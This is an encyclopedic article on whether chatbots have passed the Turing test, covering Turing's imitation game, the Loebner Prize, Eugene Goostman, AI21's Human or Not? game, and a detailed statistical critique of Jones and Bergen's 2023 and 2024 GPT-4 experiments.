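# Whether chatbots have passed the Turing test: the 2024 GPT-4 study, its successors and its critics

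## What Turing proposed and what would count as passing

In the Turing test, a person questions hidden partners by text and must tell human from machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed a version of the test. Whether they were right depends partly on what happened in their experiment and partly on what passing means, which Turing defined much less firmly than popular accounts suggest.

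### The imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions had to come from ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about a guessing game.

In Turing's game, an interrogator alone in a room exchanges messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but saying that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify the players by voice. Turing then asked whether the interrogator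 would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Taken literally, this means the machine impersonates a woman, and some commentators read it that way. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, thinks that reading is unlikely because Turing later gives the other hidden part to a man in the same paper, and in a radio discussion two years after the paper the machine has to pretend to be a man. In the version now standard, the interrogator knows that one hidden player is a human and the other is a machine. Researchers call the hidden players witnesses, a word Turing also used.

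Restricting the game to text hides voices and also separates a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The conversation can cover almost any subject. The paper's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a small chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error. Some pages later, however, he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because deadly accuracy would unmask it, so the game called for impersonation as well as ability from the start.

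Turing also saw that the test might be unfair to machines, because a machine could do something that ought to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do, and lose as a result. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. Copeland concludes that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking rather than a definition. On this reading, a machine that passes thinks, but one that fails may also think. Many philosophers deny that passing is enough to show that a machine thinks.

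### A forecast or a pass mark

In the paper's most quoted sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that, after five minutes of questioning, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the witnesses correctly. He had in mind machines that would store about a billion binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000 digits.

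Turing gave the 70% figure as a prediction, in a sentence that begins "I believe" and in a passage where he lays out personal opinions before turning to objections. Some discussions of the test have made a target of the corresponding 30%, the rate at which the machine would fool interrogators. The target is appealing because this is the only place in the paper where Turing supplies a figure, a time limit and a kind of interrogator together, and because he did imagine a trial with many interrogators and compiled statistics. But the question he had put in place of "Can machines think?" was a comparison between two games, which no fixed percentage can answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the prediction. The percentage, the time and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted in the test, and Turing fixed them only in the prediction.

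A 1952 BBC broadcast also supports the forecast reading. In it, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. If 30% after five minutes counted as passing, his 1950 and 1952 predictions would differ by half a century. Turing may have grown more cautious in those two years, but it is simpler to suppose that he was dating two different achievements. The forecast reading is consistent with most of what its opponents can cite, with one exception.

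The exception is in the same round table, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), where Turing required the machine to fool only a "considerable proportion" of a jury, which could be less than half.

### What the 1950 paper left open

Turing did not fix the number of games or their length. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he did not even require a time limit, so interrogators might play until they felt sure. He mentions the "average interrogator" only in his forecast. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that Turing's paper gives no guidance on whether the participants should be laypeople or experts, how much they should know about one another, or what should motivate them.

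These gaps greatly affect how hard the test is. An interrogator who knows the usual failings of chatbots, and has an hour and the chance of a cash prize, is much harder to fool than a passer-by with five minutes to spare. The test is also easier for a machine to pass when the human witness is a child, someone with a weak command of the language, or a bored adult who makes no effort to convince the interrogator.

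Even the rules of questioning are in dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says the test excludes the trick questions computer scientists like to use to expose chatbots, such as sentences whose pronouns can be resolved only with common sense. That is hard to reconcile with IEEE Spectrum's account of the 1952 broadcast, in which Turing allowed the interrogator to ask "anything" and the machine to use all sorts of tricks.

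### One witness or two

In Turing's main version, a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human. The machine's score is its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness, either a human or a machine, and says which it is. The score is the pass rate, the share of games in which interrogators judge a given type of witness to be human.

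Turing's own writing gives some support to the two-party test. He compared the game with one player removed to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his 1952 version, each juror questions one hidden player at a time. He also warned that in this format, jurors afraid of being fooled may answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

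The two-party test is easier to run, and Jones and Bergen, who used it in 2024, add that it removes the influence of a third player, who may be an unusually convincing or unconvincing human. In their 2026 paper, they argue for the three-party test, which lets the interrogator compare the machine with a real person instead of an idea of one. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two is human, so a general tendency to suspect or trust cannot distort the verdict. Jones and Bergen also hold that a good two-party score shows that people easily mistake the machine for a human, whereas a 50% win rate in a three-party test shows that they cannot tell it from one.

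Suppose that interrogators in a two-party test judge a machine human in 50 games out of 100, and judge real people human in 80 out of 100. They do no better than chance on the machine, but they are right in 130 of the 200 games overall, or 65%, so they must be picking up something that separates machines from people. This result can't occur in a three-party test, because the machine's human rival loses every game the machine wins.

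### Three pass marks

The lowest pass mark in use is 30%, which comes from Turing's forecast. Jones and Bergen consider it arbitrary, and it is also weak, since interrogators who are right 70% of the time can clearly tell a difference.

They prefer chance level, 50%, the rate expected if interrogators tossed a coin. Interrogators have no useful way to detect a machine that reaches this level. This standard fits the practical worry about strangers online, where a user meets one correspondent at a time and has to decide whether it is a person or a machine.

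The third mark requires interrogators to judge the machine human as often as they judge real people human. In a three-party test this is the same as chance level. In a two-party test it is usually stricter, but not always. If wary interrogators judge both the machine and real people to be human only 40% of the time, the machine falls below chance level but still does as well as a person. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, raise the complaint that the comparison is unfair because the machine must deceive while the human need only be honest. Turing's original game addresses this by having both a man and a machine pretend to be women, but an interrogator who does not suspect a machine will question it less sharply.

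The human score also changes. It falls as programs improve, because interrogators start to take real people for machines. A new system may therefore meet the third mark partly because earlier systems have made interrogators suspicious.

### The trouble with a null result

Using chance level as the pass mark has a statistical drawback, because it requires showing that a machine's score does not differ from 50%. The usual significance tests are designed to detect differences. A finding of no difference, called a null result, may mean that none exists or that the experiment was too small or too careless to detect it.

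Suppose a machine passes as human in 7 games out of 20, a rate of 35%. A fair coin gives seven heads or fewer in about 13 of every 100 such runs, so the result is compatible with chance, and a hasty experimenter might announce a pass. At the same rate over 200 games, the machine would pass as human 70 times, and a fair coin gives 70 heads or fewer less than once in ten thousand runs. The machine performs equally well in both experiments, but only the second has enough games to show that its rate is below 50%. A report of "no significant difference from 50%" therefore means little without the number of games or, better, the range of true rates consistent with the data.

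If interrogators click at random, every witness scores about 50%, no matter how many games are played. The standard precaution is a manipulation check, a condition included to show that the experiment could have detected a difference if there was one. Here it is a weak program that any attentive person should recognize as a machine. In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen committed to counting GPT-4 as passing only if its score was not significantly below chance and the weak program's score was significantly below chance.

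This rules out an experiment in which everybody guesses, but it is less reliable at ruling out one in which only some people do. If 40% of interrogators guess and the rest always catch the weak program, it will score 20% and the check will seem to have worked. But a better machine that fools the attentive interrogators 40% of the time would score 44% overall, because the guessers pull its score closer to chance, making it harder to distinguish from chance. A tougher comparison program would help. So would the more conservative rule that Jones and Bergen mention in the 2023 paper, that a machine should have to beat the chosen mark, because random guessing cannot push a true rate above 50%.

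### ELIZA, language models and preregistration

The weak program is usually ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966 and named after Eliza Doolittle. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looks for key words in what the user types. These trigger rules for taking the sentence apart, and further rules assemble a reply. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, who can naturally answer a remark with a question. The program doesn't understand the conversation, yet users credited it with human qualities. People even demanded privacy to confide in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. The tendency to credit even simple programs with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect, and ELIZA's own score in a Turing test gives a rough measure of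 it.

The large language models that revived interest in the test work quite differently. They learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text, and their developers then adjust them using feedback on their answers. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far and on a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. Experimenters can use a persona prompt to have the model play a particular kind of person with a particular style of speech. Jones and Bergen observe that without any prompt, a model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. A Turing test score therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and the same model may do well with one prompt and badly with another.

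There are many possible prompts, pass marks and ways of counting games, so an experimenter who has already seen the results could find a combination that yields a pass. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Readers can then tell that the researchers chose the pass mark before they knew the results, though it may still be the wrong one.

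## Contests and public online games

People began staging Turing tests as public events in 1991. Over the next three decades or so, organisers recruited interrogators through newspaper advertisements and personal invitations, and eventually let anyone with a web browser join.

### The Loebner Prize

The first regular contest was the idea of Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment. In 1990 he pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses nobody could distinguish from a human's. Each year the most human-like entry won a bronze medal and a small cash prize, "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense", even if no program came close to passing.

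The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, and described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers advertised in a newspaper for interrogators and chose ten people with "no special expertise in computer science". They thought no program of the day had any chance in an open conversation, so they limited each witness to one announced topic and barred the interrogators from using "trickery or guile". Faulty equipment eliminated two of the four human witnesses, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

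Joseph Weintraub's program won with the announced topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten interrogators took it for a human. Much of the time it repeated their own sentences with the pronouns swapped, as ELIZA had done in the 1960s, but nonsense need not expose a program when the topic is whimsy. Shieber called this trick "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient, whose evasions look like symptoms. Three interrogators mistook a human witness, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine, and at least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

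Five out of ten is chance level, so Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, until the prize committee threatened to sue. Shieber thought the contest was misconceived. He compared it to an annual prize for human-powered flight founded in Leonardo da Vinci's day. The first winner would have put springs on his shoes, and every later winner would have used bigger springs, because nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year.

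The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995 and kept changing the other rules. In 2000, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), interrogators talked for about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four humans and then ranked all ten. In 2008 they had five minutes to question a human and a program side by side, and a program called Elbot deceived three of the twelve interrogators. From 2010 they had 25 minutes for each pair.

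The programs did badly in the longer format. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) names that year's interrogators as a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, a specialist in knowledge representation and two technology journalists. Each met all four finalists, and none was fooled. Four schoolboys on a junior panel, who had ten minutes for each round, weren't fooled either. Non-experts could evidently catch the programs of 2011 if the conversation lasted a little while. Later panels also included non-experts. The 2014 panel included two computer scientists and the television presenter James May.

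No program ever won the gold medal, or the silver medal and $25,000 offered for a text-only pass, partly because of the contest's terms. By 2001, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program also had to respond verbally and visually to win gold, so nobody could have won it with a chatbot alone. Silver required a program to fool half the interrogators at that time, but three out of four by 2014, according to Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who’s there?*, an account by a member of that year's panel. Even if interrogators could not tell a program from a person and guessed, it would fool three or more out of four only about 31% of the time. But the programs of the period were far too weak for this stricter rule to matter. They mostly matched key words to stock replies, and 25 minutes of free conversation was more than enough to expose them.

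In 2019 the Loebner Prize became part of a public outreach event, which Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes. Visitors chatted with programs that they knew were programs. The organisers discontinued the contest in 2020, before anyone could enter a model like GPT-4.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The most famous claim of a pass before GPT-4 came from a different event, held at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was the first machine to pass Turing's test. Its developer, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know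 everything.

A year later, Warwick and Shah (2015) gave the details in *Can machines think?* Thirty interrogators each held five paired conversations, one with each competing program. In each, they typed to a human and a machine on a split screen for five minutes. They knew that every pair contained one human and one machine, but they marked the two separately and could mark either as human, machine or unsure. Ten of the thirty failed to identify Eugene as a machine. Elbot came second, with 27%.

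Warwick and Shah counted ten out of thirty as a pass because they treated the 30% in Turing's forecast as the score to beat. They considered their count strict because it excluded three other interrogators who identified Eugene correctly but misjudged or were unsure about the human. Including them would have raised the score to 43%. Warwick also stressed that the conversations were unrestricted, unlike those in some earlier contests, and that an independent adjudicator had checked the results.

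The organisers announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the interrogators, ten out of thirty, that it was human. Their own transcripts and verdicts make the result look much weaker. Only six of the ten marked Eugene as human, and the other four were unsure. Four of the six also marked the real human as human, though they knew that one of the pair had to be a machine. That leaves two of the thirty interrogators who took Eugene for the human and the real human for the machine, which is what winning a three-party test would normally mean. Eugene had to exceed 30%, and nine out of thirty is exactly 30%, so even by the organisers' count it passed by a single interrogator.

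Researchers immediately disputed the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber noted that the interrogators had unmasked Eugene nearly 70% of the time, far more often than chance. One interrogator, a colleague of his, estimated that they managed four or five exchanges with each witness, because the five minutes covered both conversations and the system was slow. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan complained that using a persona that excused limited communication bent the rules. He added that if fooling 30% were enough, PARRY had already passed in 1972, when it fooled 48% of a group of psychiatrists. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, called the claim premature.

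Eugene was also easy to catch. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has. Eugene said between two and four, and gave the same answer for an ant.

Warwick and Shah answered the complaint about Eugene's persona by saying that it seldom revealed the basis of its character in the ten conversations. The verdicts cast doubt on this reply, because four of the six interrogators who called Eugene human also described it as a non-native speaker of English. They had apparently noticed the odd language and found a human explanation for it. In the organisers' favour, one of the six was an expert on robotics, so inexperience can't account for every mistake. Weak competition from the human witnesses also helped Eugene's score. They were unpaid and told only to be themselves, and they often gave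 short, dull answers, while Eugene kept asking questions and changing the subject.

### Human or Not?

In 2023 the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs turned the test into an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month and made over 10 million guesses. In each game, a player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players took turns sending messages of up to 100 characters and had 20 seconds to write each one, so a typical chat contained four or five messages from each side.

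The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and used a large collection of persona prompts. One bot played a veterinarian in Honolulu and could use that morning's local weather and headlines. The software delayed replies to imitate typing, and some bots left the chat when a player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% when it was a bot, so the pass rate was 73% for humans and about 40% for bots. Jannai and colleagues compared the 68% with Turing's forecast and described the 60% as not much better than chance. The comparison with Turing's forecast is shaky because the overall figure depends on how often players met a bot. With equal numbers of human and machine partners, the same players would have scored 66.5%. Over millions of games, a rate of 60% can't be luck, so players could tell the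 difference, though not reliably.

Jones and Bergen criticised the game's design. Two-minute conversations with 20-second turns were too short for complex questions. Players had no fixed roles, so those who should have been interrogating also spent time trying to convince others that they were human. The game also included no weak program such as ELIZA for comparison, so it could not rule out that many players were simply inattentive. They cannot all have been guessing, because they would then have called humans and bots human equally often, and they did not. But without a comparison program, nobody can say how much guessing raised the bots' pass rate.

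The missing roles also led many players to imitate bots for fun, Jannai and colleagues report. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. Partners still recognised as human 75% of the players who used such phrases, slightly more than average. The players most often mistaken for bots pasted in replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

### The 2023 public test of GPT-4

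Jones and Bergen built their own site, turingtest.live, to correct some of these faults. In each game, one person was the interrogator, conversations could last five minutes, and messages could run to 300 characters. The site included ELIZA and the older model GPT-3.5 for comparison. Jones and Bergen recruited players through social media, and 1,979 people completed 6,845 games. They then discarded nearly a third of the games, leaving 4,730. They excluded almost all of these because the interrogator had met only machines in the previous three rounds, often when no other human was online, and might have come to expect another machine.

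They tested 45 machine witnesses, each combining a model, a prompt and a temperature setting, which controls how random the word choice is. The table lists pass rates for some of them by code name, with the number of games in brackets.

| Witness | All games | Interrogator's first game only |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% (793) | 63% (308) |
| GPT-4, "Dragon" | 50% (855) | 51% (709) |
| GPT-4, "Sierra" | 39% (90) | 38% (37) |
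| GPT-4, "November" | 31% (446) | 43% (87) |
| ELIZA | 22% (171) | 15% (39) |
| GPT-4, AI21 Labs prompt | 21% (43) | 32% (22) |
| GPT-3.5, "November" | 20% (79) | 26% (19) |
| GPT-4, "India" | 6% (18) | 11% (9) |

Dragon's pass rate was 49.7%, statistically indistinguishable from chance and well below the human rate. Its prompt described a young, slightly rude player who types in lower case, is bad at maths and isn't trying very hard to convince anyone. It was lightly revised from the Sierra prompt to make the character less informal. Such small changes had large and unpredictable effects. When Jones and Bergen lowered only the temperature, from 1 to 0.7, Dragon's pass rate dropped from 50% to 30%, but a similar change to another prompt made almost no difference. The model also mattered, since GPT-3.5 passed in only 14% of its 28 games with the Dragon prompt.

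The number of games varied so much because the site favoured successful witnesses. Before each game against a machine, the software drew a plausible pass rate at random for every machine witness, based on its wins and losses so far, and chose the witness with the highest draw. Promising prompts were therefore used often, and poor ones soon dropped out. This is an efficient way to find a good prompt, but it leaves too few games to estimate the pass rates of poor ones precisely. India's 6% comes from one success in 18 games, and a true rate as high as about 27% could have produced it. Dragon's figure is much more precise, with a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points.

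However, Dragon faced less experienced interrogators, and interrogators became more accurate with practice. More than four-fifths of its games were against first-time players, compared with about two-fifths of the human witnesses' games. Counting only first games gives a fairer comparison and reduces the human lead from 16 points to 12, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, surprised many people by scoring slightly higher than the best version of GPT-3.5 and beating several versions of GPT-4. Jones and Bergen suggest that it benefited from lacking the verbosity and helpfulness that players had learned to associate with chatbots. Some interrogators thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

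Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous. GPT-4 reached chance level with one prompt out of dozens, it scored below the human participants, and the study was not preregistered.

### Volunteers and changing rules

The human score was also uncertain. Players on turingtest.live were unpaid, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Jones and Bergen thought this probably lowered the human score and raised the machines' scores. Repeated matches with machines tended to lower GPT-4's score, because interrogators who expect a machine are harder to fool. How far these biases offset each other is unknown, and more games would not remove them. "Human or Not?" collected over 10 million guesses, but its players never registered and could play as often as they liked, so nobody knows who they were or how much a minority of enthusiasts affected the averages.

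Comparisons between witnesses on the same site are safer because they drew on much the same pool of volunteers under the same rules. There is good evidence that people passed as human more often than GPT-4 with the Dragon prompt, and that this version of GPT-4 passed far more often than ELIZA. The evidence is weaker for any estimate of how many members of the public GPT-4 would have fooled.

Comparisons across events are even less reliable. AI21 Labs' bots passed in about 40% of their games, but when Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the company's published prompts, it passed in only 21%. That result came from one prompt and 43 games, and their study's longer conversations and fixed roles may explain much of the difference. Comparisons over longer periods give absurd rankings. By raw score, Weintraub's whimsical program of 1991, which fooled five of ten interrogators, did as well as GPT-4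 in 2023 and better than Eugene Goostman in 2014.

Public games continued after 2023 with another set of rules. In Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues' *The Turing Game* (2025), two humans and a chatbot share a conversation, and each human tries to identify the other human. For their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen instead recruited 500 people through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned who would question whom.

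## The 2024 randomised experiment with GPT-4

Jones and Bergen had found a promising prompt through their public site, but they could not control who played there. For the follow-up, they paid participants, let each play once and decided beforehand what would count as a pass. They registered five hypotheses in February 2024 and posted the results as a preprint on 9 May, before peer review.

### One game each

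Participants first read that they would be randomly paired with a human or an AI. The software then sorted them into five groups. One group served as human witnesses, with instructions to persuade the interrogator that they were human. The other four groups were interrogators. One questioned GPT-4, one GPT-3.5, one ELIZA and one the human witnesses.

Jones and Bergen planned for 500 people, 100 in each group. They dropped 32 people who had used the site before and seven who left before the witness had sent a message. The final sample was 402 interrogators, who each played one game. The witness was a human in 101 games, GPT-3.5 in 101, GPT-4 in 100 and ELIZA in 100. The interrogators were 35 years old on average, and most of them talked to a chatbot at least once a month. The task paid $2.50 for about ten minutes. Jones and Bergen mention no bonus for a correct verdict, so interrogators had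 little reason beyond curiosity to try hard.

Interrogators on the public site had improved with practice and come to expect machines. The new experiment limited each person to one game, so nobody had time to learn the persona's habits or work out how many of the witnesses were machines.

The game looked like an ordinary messaging app. The interrogator wrote first, and the two sides then took turns sending one message each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and pasting was not allowed. After five minutes, or sooner if they had decided, interrogators chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and gave a reason.

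Language models can produce text faster than people can type it, so the software delayed every reply from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply to imitate typing, about 0.03 seconds for each character of the previous message to imitate reading, and a random pause to imitate thinking. A 30-character answer to a 60-character question therefore took about 12 seconds plus the random pause. The simulated typing speed was about 40 words a minute, which is ordinary for a person. The app also showed a "typing" animation two to five seconds into every wait, whatever the witness was doing, so the animation didn't reveal whether the witness was human.

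The wait before a game could have been another clue, because finding a free person takes time and starting a program doesn't. The software therefore delayed each machine game by the average wait in the last five games with human witnesses. If an interrogator in the human group had waited about 105 seconds and no witness had come free, the software supplied a machine instead. Those interrogators got a machine because of a shortage of people, not because of the original random draw, and the preprint doesn't report how many there were. This probably had little effect on the results, since a long wait has no obvious connection to skill at spotting machines.

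### A witness who isn't really trying

Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompt, a light revision of the "Dragon" prompt that had a 49.7% pass rate on the public site. They changed it to present the model as a fellow Prolific worker and updated the news in it.

The prompt opens by describing Dragon's persona, a young person who types in lower case. The player is "kind of sassy", teases or flatters the interrogator, and never uses a full sentence when a word or two will do. The player swears now and then, doesn't know much and doesn't mind admitting it. Several lines are meant to prevent overacting. The model may very occasionally use "bet" or "fr" but never "innit" or "mate", and it should limit slang and misspellings, especially at the start, because the player doesn't know the interrogator yet.

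The prompt then gives the rules of the game, a description of the screen, the pay for the task, and news from the previous two years, including the score of that month's Super Bowl and the top of the Billboard chart. The model should keep most messages under 30 characters, guess if someone asks about the weather, and never suggest that it is an AI. For every game the software added a common American first name, an American city and the languages the player spoke. It favoured cities whose residents had often visited the site and were likely to be free at that hour. Before every message it also added the local time and the number of minutes left, so that the model could answer questions about them.

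The persona let GPT-4 dismiss requests for a long multiplication or a translation, which hid both the mistakes it would have made and the answers that would have been too good for a person. Eugene Goostman's persona had served a similar purpose, but it also had to excuse broken English. The GPT-4 persona was a fluent young American whom interrogators could easily imagine meeting on Prolific.

GPT-4 was also far better prepared than the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen had developed its prompt by reading transcripts and verdicts from the public games, while the witnesses had a short page of rules and a single goal. Convincing a suspicious stranger in five minutes that you are human takes skill, even for a person, and the witnesses had not practised it.

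### Who was blind to what

Jones and Bergen describe the experiment as randomised, controlled and preregistered. Some accounts also call it double-blind, a term Jones and Bergen don't use. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat them know who is getting the drug. In this experiment, as in any Turing test, the interrogators didn't know whether a witness was a human or a machine. But the human witnesses knew they were human, because their task was to prove it.

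The experiment was closest to single-blind, but the lack of a second blind party matters less than it would in medicine, where doctors who know which patients are getting the drug may treat them differently. Software assigned the witnesses, ran the games and recorded the verdicts, so no experimenter had an opportunity to influence the result. Afterwards, one of the two researchers and an assistant sorted the interrogators' strategies and reasons into categories. Jones and Bergen do not mention hiding the witnesses' identities from the two people doing the sorting. Knowing the identities might have biased the categories, but it could not affect the pass rates, which come directly from the verdicts.

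The interrogators also didn't know that three-quarters of them faced a machine. The instructions said only that the match was random, which most people would take to mean even odds. They answered "human" in 195 of the 402 games (49%), which fits that belief.

### Pass rates and five predictions

The table gives the results. The counts follow from the percentages and test statistics in the preprint. The last column shows the range of true pass rates reasonably consistent with each result. Jones and Bergen report these ranges for GPT-4 and ELIZA, and the other two come from the same kind of calculation.

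| Witness | Games | "Human" verdicts | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 101 | 68 | 67% | 58–76% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 54 | 54% | 44–63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 101 | 51 | 50% | 41–60% |
| ELIZA | 100 | 22 | 22% | 15–31% |

Jones and Bergen predicted that GPT-4 would score at chance level and ELIZA below it, the two conditions their registered rule set for a pass. They tested this with logistic regression, which uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage. Even odds have a logarithm of zero, and GPT-4's odds of 54 to 46 have a logarithm of 0.16. The standard error, which measures how much that estimate would vary across repeated experiments, is 0.20, and dividing 0.16 by 0.20 gives a z of 0.80. A fair coin would land at least that far from an even split in about 42% of such experiments (p = 0.42), so GPT-4's score is compatible with chance. ELIZA's z was −5.24, which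 chance would almost never produce, so GPT-4 passed under the registered rule.

These figures come from the preprint's methods section. The results section gives z = 0.14 and p = 0.482 for the same test, but these values are inconsistent, because a z of 0.14 corresponds to a p of about 0.89. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since the result is far from significant with any of these values.

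A more important slip concerns Jones and Bergen's prediction that human witnesses would pass more often than GPT-4. They report that this was so, with z = 2.42 and p of about 0.02. But humans passed in 68 of 101 games and GPT-4 in 54 of 100, which gives z = 1.93 and p = 0.054, just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. The reported 2.42 is exactly what the counts give for humans against GPT-3.5. Similarly, the z of 4.11 reported for GPT-4's lead over ELIZA is the value for GPT-3.5 against ELIZA. The correct value for GPT-4 is 4.54, which makes its lead even clearer. Jones and Bergen probably ran one regression that compared every witness with GPT-3.5, then read the results as comparisons with GPT-4.

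The human lead over GPT-4 is therefore borderline in this experiment. A one-sided test gives p = 0.027, and is defensible because Jones and Bergen had predicted the direction. Anyone who cites the published p as firm proof that people outscored GPT-4 is relying on a figure that seems to be for a different machine.

Two predictions failed. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than GPT-3.5 (p = 0.62), and interrogators who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate than the rest. GPT-3.5's result was also statistically indistinguishable from chance, so it would have passed by the same standard, which the preprint's title leaves out. GPT-3.5 had done far worse on the public site with almost the same prompt. The interrogators, the details of the prompt and perhaps the version of the model had all changed in between, and the experiment cannot show which change made the difference.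 Because an older and clearly weaker model also met the standard, meeting it is little evidence of how advanced GPT-4 was.

### How far interrogators could tell

The preprint is titled *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, and the press interpreted the result in much the same way. The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes Turing test* reported a pass by the researchers' 50% standard. That standard applies only to GPT-4's results, but whether people can distinguish GPT-4 from a human also depends on how often interrogators judged real people to be human.

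If interrogators judged 100 humans and 100 copies of GPT-4 at the rates seen in the experiment, they would correctly identify 67 of the humans and 46 of the machines. That is 113 correct verdicts out of 200, or 56.5%, whereas random guessing would average 100. The difference is about one extra correct verdict in every fifteen games. This advantage is too small to rely on for screening strangers online, but if it is real, "cannot distinguish" is too strong.

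Whether interrogators could tell GPT-4 from humans better than chance depends on the 13-point gap in how often each was judged human. On this experiment alone, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 27 points, which would put the interrogators' accuracy between 50% and 63%. Jones and Bergen had found a 12-point gap among first-time interrogators in about a thousand public games with almost the same prompt. Two quite different groups of people produced nearly the same gap, so it is probably real.

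GPT-4 did not fall significantly below chance, but an experiment of this size will often miss a moderate shortfall, although it can detect one as large as ELIZA's. With 100 games, GPT-4's result would have been significantly below chance only if it had passed 40 times or fewer. A machine with a true pass rate of 45% would pass more often than that in about four out of five such experiments, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so in nearly half. Narrowing the margin of error to five points either way would take nearly 400 games with GPT-4. The public games provide some of the missing evidence, since GPT-4 played 855 of them with the Dragon prompt. Together, the two studies place GPT-4 with this persona close to chance and rule out a large shortfall.

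Jones and Bergen argue that careless interrogators did not produce the result, citing ELIZA's low score and the 73% average confidence of interrogators who judged GPT-4 human. The confidence ratings are weak evidence. More confident interrogators were more accurate when the witness was ELIZA, but this link was weaker for the two GPT models and reversed for human witnesses.

ELIZA's score is more useful because it limits how many interrogators could have been guessing. If every attentive interrogator caught ELIZA and guessers called it human half the time, its 22% pass rate means that at most 44% were guessing. If 44% were guessing in every group, the attentive interrogators would have judged GPT-4 human about 57% of the time and real people about 81% of the time. GPT-4 would still have reached chance level, so the registered pass holds even in this worst case. But inattention would have narrowed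 the gap between GPT-4 and real people from 24 points to 13.

Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret because about three-quarters of the witnesses were machines. Across all four kinds of witness, interrogators were right in 242 of 402 games, or 60%. Someone who always answered "AI" would have been right in 301, or 75%, but nobody had told the interrogators how common machines were. Raw accuracy depends heavily on the mix of witnesses, and all four pass rates come from interrogators who thought a human about as likely as a machine. If they had known the true odds, they would presumably have been more suspicious of everyone, and GPT-4's pass rate might well have dropped below 50%.

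### Mitchell's objections

In August 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected in the journal Science to the experiment's format, length and pass mark. She also doubts that fluent conversation proves thought. Jones and Bergen had defended the format and pass mark in the preprint, and have since tried a different format and longer games.

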